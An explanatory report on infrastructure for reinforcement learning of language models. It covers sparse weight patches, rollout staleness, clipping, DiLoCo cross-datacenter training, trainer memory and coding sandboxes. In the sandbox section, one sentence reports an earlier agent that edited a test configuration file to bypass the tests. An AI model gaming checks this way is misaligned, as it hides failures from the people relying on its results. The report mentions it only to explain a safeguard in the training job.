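Each time the trainer updates the weights, the generator's copies of the model go out of date. Inside one cluster, a fast network can replace them quickly. *SparseRL-Sync* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that a Moonshot AI system updates a trillion-parameter model across thousands of GPUs in about 20 seconds. Idle serving machines may be in another region, with a much slower connection to the trainer. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) cites a run across several locations in which sending a 32-billion-parameter model to the generator took 14 minutes on average.

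A run can work over slow connections by sending less data and by letting the generator use old weights for a while. Cursor's Composer 2 run did both.

### Why most served weights don't change

The trainer keeps a precise copy of each weight, usually in 32 bits, while the generator often uses a copy rounded to a 16-bit format called BF16. Between 1 and 2, BF16 has 128 steps, each about 0.0078 wide. A weight near 1 that starts in the middle of its rounding interval has to move by about 0.0039 before the generator's copy changes.

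Most updates are far smaller than the gap between neighboring BF16 values. The usual optimizer, Adam, divides each weight's average recent gradient by a measure of that gradient's typical size, so the step is close to the learning rate however large the gradient is. Reinforcement learning on language models often uses a learning rate of about 0.000003, so a weight near 1 would need about 1,300 steps in the same direction to reach the next BF16 value.

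Typical weights are smaller than 1, and BF16 values lie closer together for smaller numbers. In five models Miahi and Belilovsky examined, the median weight magnitude was 0.01 to 0.018. A weight of 0.01 needs to move by only about 0.00004, or 13 training steps, for its BF16 value to change. A single step would normally be enough only for weights smaller than about 0.0008, and 95% to 98% of the weights were larger than that.

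Miahi and Belilovsky then trained models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on math problems for 400 steps. In an average step, about 99% of the BF16 weights did not change, although about 99% of the gradients were not zero. The trainer was adjusting nearly the whole model, but most of the adjustments were too small to change the weights once they were rounded to BF16. Its 32-bit copy keeps those small changes, so they can add up and alter the BF16 copy many steps later.

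A higher learning rate would change more weights, but training became unstable above about 0.000005. The learning rates that keep training stable therefore also keep the number of changed weights low.

Hu, Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern in larger models and other kinds of training. With a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, 99.3% to 99.4% of BF16 weights stayed the same in five settings, including asynchronous training and training on agent tasks. An average update changed 2.4% of the weights in FP16 (a 16-bit format with finer steps than BF16), 0.6% in BF16 and 0.07% in an 8-bit format. In models of up to 671 billion parameters, at least 98% of BF16 weights stayed the same.

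The changes are scattered through the model. After an update, only 5% to 6% of the 30-billion-parameter model's tensors, the blocks in which software stores weights, were unchanged. Even in the experts, which each process only some of the tokens, 98% of the tensors changed in each of ten consecutive updates. Skipping unchanged tensors therefore saves little, so a system has to identify the individual weights that changed.

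### Building a patch

PULSESync, Miahi and Belilovsky's system, rounds the trainer's weights to BF16 and compares them bit by bit with the previous version. It records the position and new value of every weight that changed. If these were the 40th, 1,000th and 1,003rd weights, it would store the positions as the gaps 40, 960 and 3, because small numbers take up less space. It then compresses the list and sends it to the generator, which decompresses it and overwrites the listed weights.

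The patch contains new values rather than differences to add, so rounding errors can't build up over a series of patches. The generator gets exactly the BF16 weights it would get by downloading the whole model.

Hu, Zhao and colleagues calculate the saving as follows. A full copy uses two bytes for every weight. A simple patch uses two bytes for each changed value and four for its position. If ρ is the share of weights that changed:

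full size / patch size = 2 / (6ρ) = 1 / (3ρ)

When 0.62% of the weights change, the patch is 54 times smaller than a full copy of the model. Storing the gaps between changed positions and compressing the values reduces each changed weight from 6 bytes to about 3.2, making the patch about 100 times smaller than the full copy. A 30-billion-parameter model would then need about 600 megabytes per update instead of 60 gigabytes.

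Miahi and Belilovsky tested PULSESync over the public internet with 7-billion-parameter models, training one on math and one on code. The average patch was 108 megabytes, compared with 14 gigabytes for the full model. Both models improved steadily in accuracy, and checksums confirmed that every transfer reproduced the weights exactly.

Hu, Zhao and colleagues compared patches with full copies over 500 steps with the 30-billion-parameter model, and the average reward was 0.738 with both. They also timed updates of a 106-billion-parameter model from 64 training GPUs to 64 rollout GPUs. Without the cluster's fastest network, a full update took 45.6 seconds and a patch took 2.3 seconds. They estimate that updating a 671-billion-parameter model would take nearly five minutes with full updates and about 10.5 seconds with patches. But this slower network still carried about 180 gigabits a second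 per server, so the test provides little evidence of how patches would perform over links between distant data centers.

### Sending a terabyte model between regions

Fireworks AI gives an example closer to that situation. A full checkpoint, or saved copy of the model's weights, takes up 1,024 GiB, and the average patch takes up 20.3 GiB, about 2% of the full size. On a link of 10 gigabits a second, the minimum transfer times are:

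full checkpoint: 8.8 trillion bits / 10 billion bits per second ≈ 880 seconds

patch: 174 billion bits / 10 billion bits per second ≈ 17 seconds

| Link speed | Full checkpoint | Patch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit a second | 2.4 hours | 2.9 minutes |
| 10 gigabits a second | 15 minutes | 17 seconds |
| 100 gigabits a second | 88 seconds | 1.7 seconds |

Suppose a training step takes 5 to 15 minutes. With five-minute steps, a 10-gigabit link could deliver only one in three versions of the model in full. Sending a patch instead would occupy the link for 2% to 6% of each step.

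The whole update takes longer than the transfer alone. Fireworks reports that getting a new version to clusters around the world takes a few minutes, although loading it into GPU memory can take well under a minute. Fireworks also publishes a full checkpoint periodically, which lowers the total saving. Over 50 steps, patches cut the amount of data by about 94%, which would be consistent with two full checkpoints and 48 patches.

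To catch up, a borrowed serving machine that has answered users all day needs the latest full checkpoint and every patch since then. If there is a full checkpoint every 25 steps, downloading these would take between 15 and 22 minutes on the 10-gigabit link. That is a small part of an eight-hour night, but far too long for the one-minute gaps that Shi and colleagues found at Ant Group. To use such gaps, the machine would need to keep the rollout model in its main memory and apply the patches there while it served users.

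Adding machines at a site need not increase long-distance traffic. WEAVE, for example, sends one copy of the model over the slow link and then distributes it through each cluster's local network.

The generator also has to send its rollouts back, but these are usually smaller than a full model. At eight bytes per token for the token and its probability, 512 rollouts of 32,768 tokens take up 134 megabytes. If the trainer also needs to know which experts were chosen for each token, the total could be much larger. For a model like DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, it would be about 8 gigabytes, which would take six to seven seconds to send over the 10-gigabit link.

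### Keeping track of versions

Machines in several regions will sometimes have different versions of the model. Modal's Stitch system handles this by giving each published version a fixed identity. Jiang explains in his talk *Taking Reinforcement Learning Cross Datacenter* (2026) that each rollout request specifies which versions are acceptable. Software beside the inference engine checks the machine's current version, applies any missing patches if it can, and rejects the request if no acceptable version is available. The machine returns the version number with the rollout.

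Fireworks and Modal both sell services for training across several sites, so they have a reason to stress the benefits. Jiang's example of a 500-megabyte patch for a 500-gigabyte model is an illustration rather than a measurement. In Modal's own test with an 8-bit model, about 0.5% of the weights changed in later steps. If each changed weight took three bytes to send, the patch for a 500-gigabyte model would be about 7.5 gigabytes, 15 times the size Jiang gives. Sending it over a 10-gigabit link would still take only about six seconds.

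His example uses a 4-bit format, in which fewer weights may change. But 4-bit formats often store one scale for a whole group of weights, so the patch also has to include any scale that changes. Counting only the changed weights could underestimate the size of the patch.

The explanation for small patches also depends on the optimizer. Miahi and Belilovsky derive a limit on how far Adam can move a weight in one step, but warn that their results may not apply to Muon, an optimizer that adjusts whole matrices of weights together. Jiang also leaves this question open, and says the developers Moonshot and DeepSeek have adopted Muon for later training stages. Rounding works the same way with any optimizer, so whether patches stay small under Muon depends on how far it moves individual weights at the learning rates developers use.

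### How rollouts become stale

Smaller patches shorten the delay, but the trainer can still make several updates while the generator is working on a long rollout. Policy staleness is the number of updates between the weights that produced a rollout and the weights the trainer is about to change. Chikhi, Zuin and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Scheduling Pipeline for Multi-Instance Asynchronous Reinforcement Learning*, estimate it as:

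staleness ≈ batches already waiting + (time to deliver weights + generation time) / time per training step

Suppose training steps take 10 minutes, rollouts take 28, delivering new weights takes 2 and one batch is already waiting. Staleness is then 1 + 30/10, or 4 steps. If delivery took 15 minutes because the system sent full copies, staleness would rise to 5.3. Sending the full 1,024 GiB over a 1-gigabit link would add nearly 15 steps. Patches therefore help a lot on slow links, but on faster ones, rollout length can matter more.

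Borrowed serving machines can also increase the waiting time. Suppose the trainer uses 512 rollouts per step, and at night the extra machines raise production from 512 to 768 per step. Half a batch is left over after every step. After 16 steps, or less than three hours, eight batches are waiting, which adds eight steps of staleness. The system then has to slow the generator down or discard old rollouts, which wastes some of the borrowed capacity.

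*Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) also distinguishes staleness that builds up during generation from staleness that builds up in the queue. Its method for controlling staleness did better on math tasks than asynchronous training that used every rollout, while keeping most of the time that asynchronous training saves.

### Correcting for old weights

Like V-trace, GRPO uses an importance ratio to correct for old weights. The ratio is a token's probability under the current weights divided by its probability when the generator wrote it. GRPO takes the smaller of two numbers:

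ratio × advantage

clipped ratio × advantage

A typical clipping range is 0.8 to 1.2. In the earlier multiplication example, the correct rollout had an advantage of +1.73. Say one of its tokens had a probability of 0.20 when the generator wrote it, and later updates have raised that to 0.30. The ratio is 1.5, which is above the range, so the two numbers are 1.5 × 1.73 = 2.60 and 1.2 × 1.73 = 2.08. GRPO uses the smaller one, 2.08. Changing the token's probability slightly doesn't change this number, so the token adds nothing to the gradient.

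If the same token were in a wrong answer with an advantage of −0.58, the numbers would be −0.87 and −0.70. GRPO would use −0.87, which still depends on the ratio, so the update would make the token less probable. Clipping stops an old rollout from pushing the model further in a direction it has already moved, but still lets the rollout reverse a change in the wrong direction.

As rollouts get older, more of their tokens are likely to fall outside the range, so the trainer learns less from them. The correction is also incomplete because it adjusts for the probability of each token given the text before it, but not for the fact that the old weights produced that text too. Correcting for the whole rollout would require multiplying the ratios together, which can produce very large numbers, as it could in V-trace without a ceiling.

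Clipping also doesn't solve the numerical mismatch between the generator's and trainer's software. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* cites research in which clipping helped with stale rollouts but failed to fix the mismatch. An asynchronous run on serving machines can have both problems.

### Updating the weights during a rollout

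In PipelineRL, the generator can load new weights in the middle of a rollout and continue the same text with them. If a rollout takes 30 minutes and the weights change every 10, the first third is three steps old by the time the trainer uses it, the second third is two steps old, and the last third is one step old. If the generator kept its original weights until the rollout finished, the whole rollout would be three steps old.

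Chen and colleagues describe PipelineRL as the standard approach in open-source reinforcement learning. The Korean company Upstage used a similar design to train a 250-billion-parameter model, according to its *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026). When new weights arrive, the system briefly pauses generation and rebuilds the KV cache of every unfinished rollout. This takes extra computation but keeps the cache consistent with the new weights.

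Most asynchronous systems also limit staleness. AReaL does so by controlling when new rollouts can start and by interrupting unfinished ones when the weights change. For example, suppose the trainer uses 512 rollouts per step, in the order they started, and none may be more than four steps old. The system can then have at most 2,560 rollouts in progress or waiting, because the next one would be five steps old by the time the trainer used it.

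Upstage applies its limit to individual tokens, so it doesn't have to throw away a long rollout just because the beginning is too old. It keeps the rollout if a large enough share of its tokens is recent, and trains only on those tokens. With a required share of 60%, for example, a 10,000-token rollout with 3,000 old tokens would pass, and the trainer would use the other 7,000. If 5,000 of the 10,000 tokens were old, the rollout would not pass. Upstage also ignores any token whose importance ratio is too high or too low. Unlike GRPO's clipping, this would exclude the token in the wrong answer above.

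Upstage's system also avoids training mostly on short rollouts, which finish first. Before the first update, it generates several times as many rollouts as it needs, giving the long ones time to finish. It then groups the waiting rollouts by length and, for every batch, takes the oldest one from each group.

Tasks with a sandbox have another form of staleness. Suppose the system saves a rollout after the model has edited half the files in a programming task. By the time the rollout resumes, the trainer has changed the weights several times, so the new version has to continue from edits it might never have made, and its final reward depends partly on them. Importance ratios apply to the tokens the model writes and can't undo the changes to the files.

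In one run, Chen and colleagues updated the generator's weights every five steps, and the number of saved rollouts jumped after each update. They suspect that resuming from old sandbox states contributed to the run's low success rate, but they didn't test this separately.

### How much staleness can training tolerate?

Published limits vary. Miahi and Belilovsky cite *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced the ScaleRL training method, as recommending no more than eight steps. Chen and colleagues allowed up to 16 in their first two runs. Those runs show what developers will accept, but Chen and colleagues didn't compare them with otherwise identical runs that used fresher rollouts.

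Chikhi and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to solve mazes, using rollouts about 3.3 steps old, and found no visible loss of performance compared with synchronous training. But the test lasted only 30 updates with 16 prompts each, which may be too short for problems to appear.

A limit in steps also leaves out how far the weights move in each one. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, varied the learning rate and the number of updates between deliveries of new weights to the generator. They trained Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters using basic GRPO, without any further correction for staleness. The highest learning rate that stayed stable was roughly:

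highest stable learning rate ≈ constant / updates between deliveries

If training is stable at a learning rate of up to 0.000004 with deliveries every four updates, it should be stable only up to about 0.000001 with deliveries every 16, when rollouts are up to 15 updates old and 7.5 on average. This is because the maximum distance between the current model and the generator's copy grows with both the learning rate and the number of updates since the last delivery. Beyond some distance, the old rollouts can reinforce a movement in the wrong direction.

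Above the stable limit, training could improve for hundreds of steps before the average reward suddenly collapsed. Halving the learning rate roughly doubled the number of updates before the collapse. Short tests such as the maze experiment are therefore weak evidence about long runs, although 3.3 steps may well be safe at the learning rate Chikhi and colleagues used.

Song and colleagues' results also suggest that measuring speed alone could overstate the benefit of distant machines. If the machines make a run twice as fast but force the company to halve the learning rate, the model may learn no faster overall. This would apply only to a run already near the stable limit, and corrections like Upstage's, which Song and colleagues left out on purpose, might raise that limit. A lower learning rate would at least make the patches smaller.

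Staleness has little effect on patch size. When Miahi and Belilovsky generated new rollouts only once every 32 updates, each update still left more than 98.5% of the weights unchanged.

### Do large developers train asynchronously?

Researchers disagree about synchronous training. Wu and colleagues write in *WEAVE* that production systems have "converged on synchronous, on-policy algorithms". They say companies accept the idle time that comes with waiting because stale rollouts can reduce accuracy and make training less stable. Chen and colleagues argue that synchronous training wastes too much compute to be practical at scale.

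Each claim fits the workloads its researchers studied. Wu and colleagues, some of whom work at Alibaba, studied that company's many smaller jobs, whose rollout and training phases lasted from 50 seconds to a little over 15 minutes. Alibaba can combine these jobs so that less hardware sits idle during synchronous training. Chen and colleagues ran much larger models on coding tasks with many tool calls, where waiting for stragglers wastes far more hardware time.

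Several developers of large models have used asynchronous training. Upstage used it for its general reinforcement learning and the specialist models it trained afterward, because waiting for the longest agent rollouts would have left most of its machines idle. In Cursor's Composer 2 run, machines could load new weights during a rollout. Fireworks AI says its patch system supported that run. Hu, Zhao and colleagues describe how Cursor's inference clusters rebuilt the weights from a shared series of patches. Chikhi and colleagues, several of whom worked at Huawei, report that their asynchronous system shortened an internal training project for a telecommunications model from more than three months to two.

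These examples contradict the claim that production as a whole has settled on synchronous training. They are weaker evidence about OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, whose choices may depend on hardware and methods they haven't published. WEAVE solves a problem that exists only in synchronous training, while Fireworks sells a service that works best with asynchronous training, so each benefits from presenting its approach as the normal one.

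Synchronous training can use distant serving machines. RLBoost used interruptible machines for rollouts and still generated every batch with the latest weights. But the generator can't start the next batch until the new weights arrive, so delivery adds time to every step. On a 10-gigabit link, sending the full terabyte-sized model would lengthen a 10-minute step to 25 minutes, while sending a patch would add 17 seconds plus the time to prepare and load it.

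## Why does the weight update still need a tightly coupled cluster?

Sparse patches shrink the traffic from trainer to generator, but this method can't shrink the traffic between GPUs inside the trainer, because those GPUs exchange gradients, which are nearly all nonzero. The trainer also has to hold much more data than a generator does.

### What a trainer holds

Adam keeps two running averages for every weight, one of its gradients and one of their squares. In ordinary mixed-precision training, the GPUs compute with 16-bit weights and gradients, and the optimizer also keeps a 32-bit copy of the weights. *ZeRO* (2019), a paper on reducing training memory, puts the total memory for all of these at 16 bytes per parameter. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) gives the same breakdown as this table.

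| Data | Bytes per parameter | One trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit weights | 2 | 2 terabytes |
| 16-bit gradients | 2 | 2 terabytes |
| 32-bit copy of the weights | 4 | 4 terabytes |
| Adam's two averages | 8 | 8 terabytes |
| **Training total** | 16 | 16 terabytes |
| **Serving: weights only** | 0.5–2 | 0.5–2 terabytes |

Serving the model requires 2 terabytes of memory for its weights at 16 bits per weight, or 1 terabyte at 8 bits. Jiang gives about 500 gigabytes for a model the size of Moonshot's Kimi in a 4-bit format. The weights for serving would therefore fill 7 to 25 GPUs with 80 gigabytes each, while the trainer's data would fill 200.

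The trainer also needs memory for activations, the intermediate values that the backward pass uses. It can discard most of these and recompute them when it needs them, which takes extra arithmetic. Storing Adam's averages in 16 bits, for example, would also reduce the 16 bytes per parameter to 12.

### Dividing the model

No single GPU can hold all this, so engineers divide the work in several ways at once. One is tensor parallelism, which splits individual weight matrices across GPUs. Each GPU multiplies by its own part, and the GPUs exchange data within every layer to combine their results.

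Pipeline parallelism assigns consecutive layers to different groups of GPUs. Each group passes its output to the next, and the gradients travel in the opposite direction. This creates less traffic, but some groups sit idle at the start and end of each batch.

Expert parallelism puts a model's experts on different GPUs. In each layer that has experts, every token travels to the GPUs that hold its chosen experts, and the results travel back. When DeepSeek trained its V3 model, this traffic between servers would have taken about as long as the computation, so its engineers ran the two at the same time.

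Serving such a model also needs a fast network. In *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025) calculate that with one expert per GPU and a 400-gigabit network, the exchanges would limit V3 to 67 tokens a second per request. A much faster network linking 72 GPUs would raise the theoretical limit to about 1,200. A fleet that serves large models therefore already has groups of closely connected GPUs, though these groups may not be large enough for training.

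Data parallelism copies the whole arrangement. Each copy processes different rollouts and computes its own gradients, and the copies then have to combine them.

### Gradients and rollouts compared

The operation that combines gradients is called an all-reduce. Suppose four copies of the model compute gradients of 0.2, 0.4, −0.1 and 0.3 for the same weight. The all-reduce adds them and gives every copy the total, 0.8, or the average, 0.2. All four copies then make the same update and stay identical.

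In the usual "ring" version, each of N copies adds up one share of the gradients and then passes the finished share around. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* gives the traffic as:

data each copy sends = 2 × (N − 1) / N × size of the gradients

The gradients for a trillion-parameter model take up 2 terabytes, so if there are two copies of the model, each sends 2 terabytes per update. In a cluster with 200 GPUs per copy, each GPU sends only 10 gigabytes over its own connection, which takes 0.2 seconds at 400 gigabits a second. If the two copies were in different regions, joined by a single link running at 10 gigabits a second, the exchange would take about 27 minutes.

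The 512 long rollouts in the earlier example take up 134 megabytes, so sending them over the same 10-gigabit link takes about a tenth of a second. The gradients computed from them are about 15,000 times as large. Even with that example's 8 gigabytes of expert choices added to the rollouts, the gradients would be 250 times as large.

Timing matters as well as size, because a generator can keep working with weights that are a few updates old, while ordinary data-parallel training has to finish each all-reduce before the next update. This is a reason to send rollouts over long distances but keep the weight update in one place.

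### Exchanging updates less often

DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication training) is evidence against needing an all-reduce at every step. Each site, or learner, separately trains its own full copy of the model for many steps. The learners then compare how much their weights have changed.

Suppose a weight starts at 1.00. After 100 steps, one learner has moved it to 0.90 and another to 0.94. The average decrease is 0.08, so plain averaging would set the weight to 0.92 at both sites. DiLoCo instead treats the 0.08 as a gradient and gives it to a second, "outer" optimizer with momentum, which also takes earlier changes into account. This works much better than plain averaging. Both learners then continue from the same updated weights.

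Exchanging 2 terabytes every 100 steps averages 20 gigabytes per step, but the traffic comes in one burst. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, spreads the traffic out by sending different parts of the model at different times while training continues.

Waiting longer between exchanges can make the model worse. *Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization* (2025) compared intervals for a small language model trained on two machines. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 34.1 with an exchange at every step, 35.4 with one every 128 steps and 36.4 with one every 512. But with four machines, the 128-step version did slightly better than ordinary training, so small differences in these tests may be noise.

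DiLoCo may work better for larger models. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), a governance paper, summarizes research in which DiLoCo's performance improved relative to ordinary training as models grew, and sometimes surpassed it. Other methods also come close to ordinary training. *DeToNATION* (From, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of them, FlexDeMo, reached a validation loss similar to that of full gradient exchange.

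### Results between data centers

The most thorough recent tests come from Google. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) removed the requirement that learners wait for one another. At each step, a central program collects one part of the model from whichever learners are ready, combines the changes and sends the result back. It collects each part once every 24 steps.

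In a simulation with a 5-billion-parameter model, eight data centers and one-second steps, ordinary training needed 198 gigabits a second of bandwidth to keep the chips computing 95% of the time. Decoupled DiLoCo needed 3.3 gigabits a second, or 0.84 with the weight changes compressed to 4 bits.

Model quality stayed fairly close to that of ordinary training. With 9 billion parameters and eight learners, the average score was 68.0% on text tasks, against 67.8% for ordinary training, and 55.3% on image tasks, against 56.2%. The 5-billion-parameter model lost two points on images. In a short test with 2 billion parameters, the image score fell from 37.6% with eight learners to 33.6% with sixteen. Douillard and colleagues also cite work by Acker and colleagues in which a variant of DiLoCo produced a worse model than ordinary training, and later fine-tuning didn't close the gap.

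*Decoupled DiLoCo*, a summary for Google DeepMind (Douillard, 2026), reports that Google also used the method to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions, over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits a second. It ran more than 20 times as fast as conventional training over the same distances. The full paper calls this comparison "somewhat contrived", since a company planning conventional training across regions would arrange much more bandwidth.

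### A 72-billion-parameter run over the internet

In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) trained a much larger model on 1.1 trillion tokens, with up to 20 participants contributing to each round over the internet. They used SparseLoCo, a method from *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025) that is related to DiLoCo. In every block of 4,096 numbers, a participant sends only the 64 largest changes, using 2 bits for each change and 12 bits for its position. The participant saves the rest and adds most of it to the next round's changes, so a small change can still be sent later.

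Each round had 20 minutes of computation, covering 30 steps, and about 70 seconds of communication, so the GPUs were computing 94.5% of the time. In INTELLECT-1, an earlier training run over the internet with a 10-billion-parameter model, the figure was 82%, even though participants exchanged updates only every 100 steps.

The 70 seconds are hard to reconcile with the paper's connection limits of 500 megabits a second for downloads and 110 for uploads at each node. One compressed update is about 2 gigabytes, so downloading 19 at 500 megabits a second would take about ten minutes. The download limit may have applied to each GPU rather than to each participant. If it applied to each participant, the GPUs would have spent at least a third of their time waiting.

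The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 and 65.5% for LLM360's 65-billion-parameter K2. It did worse than both on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning. The method can therefore produce a competent model at this size, but the models' training data differed too much for these comparisons to measure any loss of quality from the slow connections. Llama 2 dates from 2023 and is far behind current models.

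*DiLoCoX* (2025) proposes a similar approach for models with more than 100 billion parameters. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that state-of-the-art pretraining still largely exchanges gradients at every step.

DiLoCo can replace one very large cluster with several smaller ones, but the GPUs within each cluster still need fast connections, so they can't be scattered. In Covenant-72B, the training state was about 1.15 terabytes at 16 bytes per parameter, and each participant needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 GPUs in one closely connected group. For a trillion-parameter model, each cluster would need the 16 terabytes of memory calculated above, which would fill 200 GPUs with 80 gigabytes each, before counting activations.

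### Training on spare GPUs

Douillard and colleagues tested whether training could use machines that are free only part of the time. They simulated a day-night cycle while training a 2-billion-parameter model, with four permanent learners and up to twelve temporary ones. The temporary learners were available for half of the total computation. With all twelve, training took 0.62 times as long as without them, and average scores hardly changed. Ordinary training with the same extra hardware took 0.80 times as long.

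The 0.62 is almost exactly the theoretical best. Half the work runs at normal speed and half runs four times as fast:

0.5 + 0.5 / 4 = 0.625

The simulation therefore assumed practically no delay when learners joined or left. Before a real learner can join, it has to copy the weights and Adam's averages from another learner. For a trillion-parameter model, that is 3 trillion numbers, or 6 terabytes at two bytes each, which would take 80 minutes on a 10-gigabit link. The copy could be worthwhile when hardware is idle for eight hours overnight, but not in the short gaps between bursts of user requests.

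Cowen and colleagues rated several kinds of work for Modal's idle GPUs, and distributed training of language models came out worst. Offline inference and agent rollouts did much better because the machines hardly need to communicate. Modal's idle GPUs may be in different regions, with no fast network between them.

Cowen and colleagues at Modal tried low-communication training. The open-source software they used to recover from failures didn't fit Modal's way of connecting machines, and the fees for moving data out of cloud providers' networks rose sharply, so they went back to inference and evolutionary algorithms. Their slides omit the model's size and the cost, so this is evidence about one company's infrastructure rather than a general limit. It still carries some weight because Modal sells scattered capacity and would benefit if training worked well on it. Jiang, also at Modal, recommends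 keeping the backward pass inside the fast cluster.

Spare generators are even less useful for pretraining, which has no rollouts to generate. A serving machine can join a pretraining run only as a learner, and its group must hold the full training state in memory. A company could do this at night if enough GPUs in one place were free at the same time. On the earlier estimate, DeepSeek may have had about 1,230 free GPUs at night, which have enough memory for a trillion-parameter learner. But the company would be switching hardware from serving to training, rather than using the serving work itself as part of the run.

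### Training only a small part

Low-rank adapters, usually called LoRA, reduce what the trainer has to update. They freeze the original weights W and add the product of two narrow matrices:

new weights = W + B × A

If W is an 8,192 × 8,192 matrix, it contains about 67 million weights. At rank 16, B is 8,192 × 16 and A is 16 × 8,192, so together they contain about 262,000 weights, or 0.4% as many as W.

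At that ratio, a trillion-parameter model would have about 4 billion trainable weights. Their full training state would take up 64 gigabytes instead of 16 terabytes, and their gradients 8 gigabytes instead of 2 terabytes. A 10-gigabit link could carry the gradients in about six seconds, so if each training step takes minutes, machines in different regions could combine them at every step. The generator also needs only the new adapter, as Jiang points out.

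The trainer still has to hold the frozen weights and run the whole model forward and backward. It doesn't need gradients for the frozen weights, which reduces the usual 6N operations per token to about 4N. A group of serving GPUs that already holds the model could add an adapter's training state fairly easily, although activations for long rollouts might not fit beside the KV cache.

Adapters come closest to letting serving machines compute updates, but they can change each matrix only in ways that B × A allows. The method also starts from a model that is already trained, so it can't replace pretraining.

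### What INTELLECT-2 distributed

In *INTELLECT-2*, Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) kept all weight updates on a trusted central cluster, while contributors around the world only generated rollouts for the 32-billion-parameter model. This differs from the same developer's earlier INTELLECT-1, which was a DiLoCo run.

Each step used 4,096 rollouts, which the trainer divided into eight updates of 512. Sending the 62 gigabytes of new weights to the contributors took 14 minutes on average. In the run with longer answers, collecting enough verified rollouts took another 29 minutes, for a total of 43. The trainer needed about 21 minutes per step, so using rollouts generated with weights two steps old kept it running almost all the time.

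Exchanging gradients at the speed of the weight broadcasts would have taken nearly two hours per step, compared with 14 minutes for the weights. A full set of 16-bit gradients is about the same size as the weights, but each step had eight updates, and each update would have needed its own exchange.

The run changed the model's scores only slightly. Its score on the AIME 2024 math competition rose from 76.6% to 78.8%, but on an instruction-following test it fell from 83.4% to 81.5%. Jaghouar and colleagues note that the starting model had already been through extensive reinforcement learning. The run is stronger evidence that distant machines can handle generation than that their work makes a model much more capable.

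### A small trainer can still be scarce

Jaghouar and colleagues report that INTELLECT-2 used about four times as much compute for inference as for training, and they expect the ratio to grow. On harder tasks, the model fails more often, so it has to generate more rollouts to find useful ones. If they are right, training takes a small and shrinking share of the compute used in reinforcement learning.

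Their ratio is much higher than the earlier operation counts suggest. With 2N operations per generated token and 6N per training token, the reported average of 4.5 would mean the trainer used only about 7% of what the contributors generated. Heavy filtering could explain that, but the figure may instead reflect how much hardware the contributors had. More efficient generation would increase the trainer's share again.

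Jiang stresses that the trainer's hardware is hard to find because enough GPUs must be available at the same time, in one region and on a fast network. A company can often rent more inference machines during a run, but it can't count on adding nodes to the training cluster.

These two positions are compatible, since one concerns the amount of compute and the other its availability. Moving rollouts elsewhere lets a company use its whole fast cluster for updates, but adding generators eventually stops helping. Judging by the trainer speeds given earlier, unlimited serving hardware would have made Chen and colleagues' first coding run at most 1.4 times as fast, and their GLM-5 run about five times as fast. To go faster than that, they would have needed a larger or more efficient trainer. Several trainers could perhaps share the work through DiLoCo, but Jaghouar and colleagues list that as future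 work for reinforcement learning, and all the DiLoCo results described above come from pretraining.

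## What does a run need besides accelerators?

Besides GPUs, a coding run needs sandboxes to execute the model's commands and verifiers to score the results. Both usually run on CPUs, so a company with idle GPUs may not be able to run more coding rollouts.

### One coding rollout

*Sandman* (Yan, Wang et al., 2026) describes how Amazon runs these rollouts. Each task has a description of a software problem, a copy of the code repository and a set of tests. A container image packages the repository with the software it needs.

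The training job first requests a sandbox. The cluster finds a server with enough free CPU and memory, assigns a network address and starts a container from the image. In one set of records, with images of 1.3 to 8.4 gigabytes, this took a median of 17.4 seconds when the server had to download the image and 4.1 seconds when it already had a copy. Some developers use small virtual machines instead of containers, which isolate the model's code more strongly but start more slowly and use more memory.

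The model then writes a command, the sandbox runs it, and the model reads the output before writing the next one. When the model stops, the training job collects the model's code changes and applies them in a second sandbox, where the tests run. The job leaves out changes to test configuration files, because an earlier agent had used one to bypass the tests. The test results determine the reward, and the job deletes both sandboxes.

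| Step | Main demand | GPU work on this rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Start the sandbox | Network, storage, some CPU | None |
| Write a command | GPU, while the sandbox holds memory | Prefill and decode |
| Run the command | CPU, sometimes storage | None |
| Run the tests | CPU and memory | None |
| Calculate the reward | Very little, unless a model judges | None, unless a model judges |
| Clean up | The cluster's control software | None |

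Cleanup can go wrong when a training job gives up on a request that the cluster has already accepted. In one of Amazon's stress tests, at least 4,181 more sandboxes were running than there were agents to use them.

### Where the GPUs wait

While one rollout waits for its sandbox, the generator can work on others, so it sits idle only if too few are ready. A waiting rollout's KV cache still takes up GPU memory unless the system drops it.

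*RollArt* (Gao, Zhao et al., 2026), a paper from the group behind ROSE, reports timings for coding runs with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 32 H800s. A normal step took 366 seconds, of which generation took 54%, training 23% and starting sandboxes 15%. When sandboxes failed to start on time, the average step took 513 seconds, and starting them took 78% of the rollout time. In production, this happened in about one step in ten.

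Sandboxes caused less delay in Amazon's runs. In three of the four groups of runs, the trainer spent 65% to 78% of its time waiting for data, but mostly for reasons other than sandboxes. Yan and colleagues traced the rollouts it was waiting for and found that getting the first sandbox took at most 0.9% of step time, while getting a fresh one for the tests took 4.5% to 6.8%. Running the tests took 8% to 11% with one set of tests and 38% with two.

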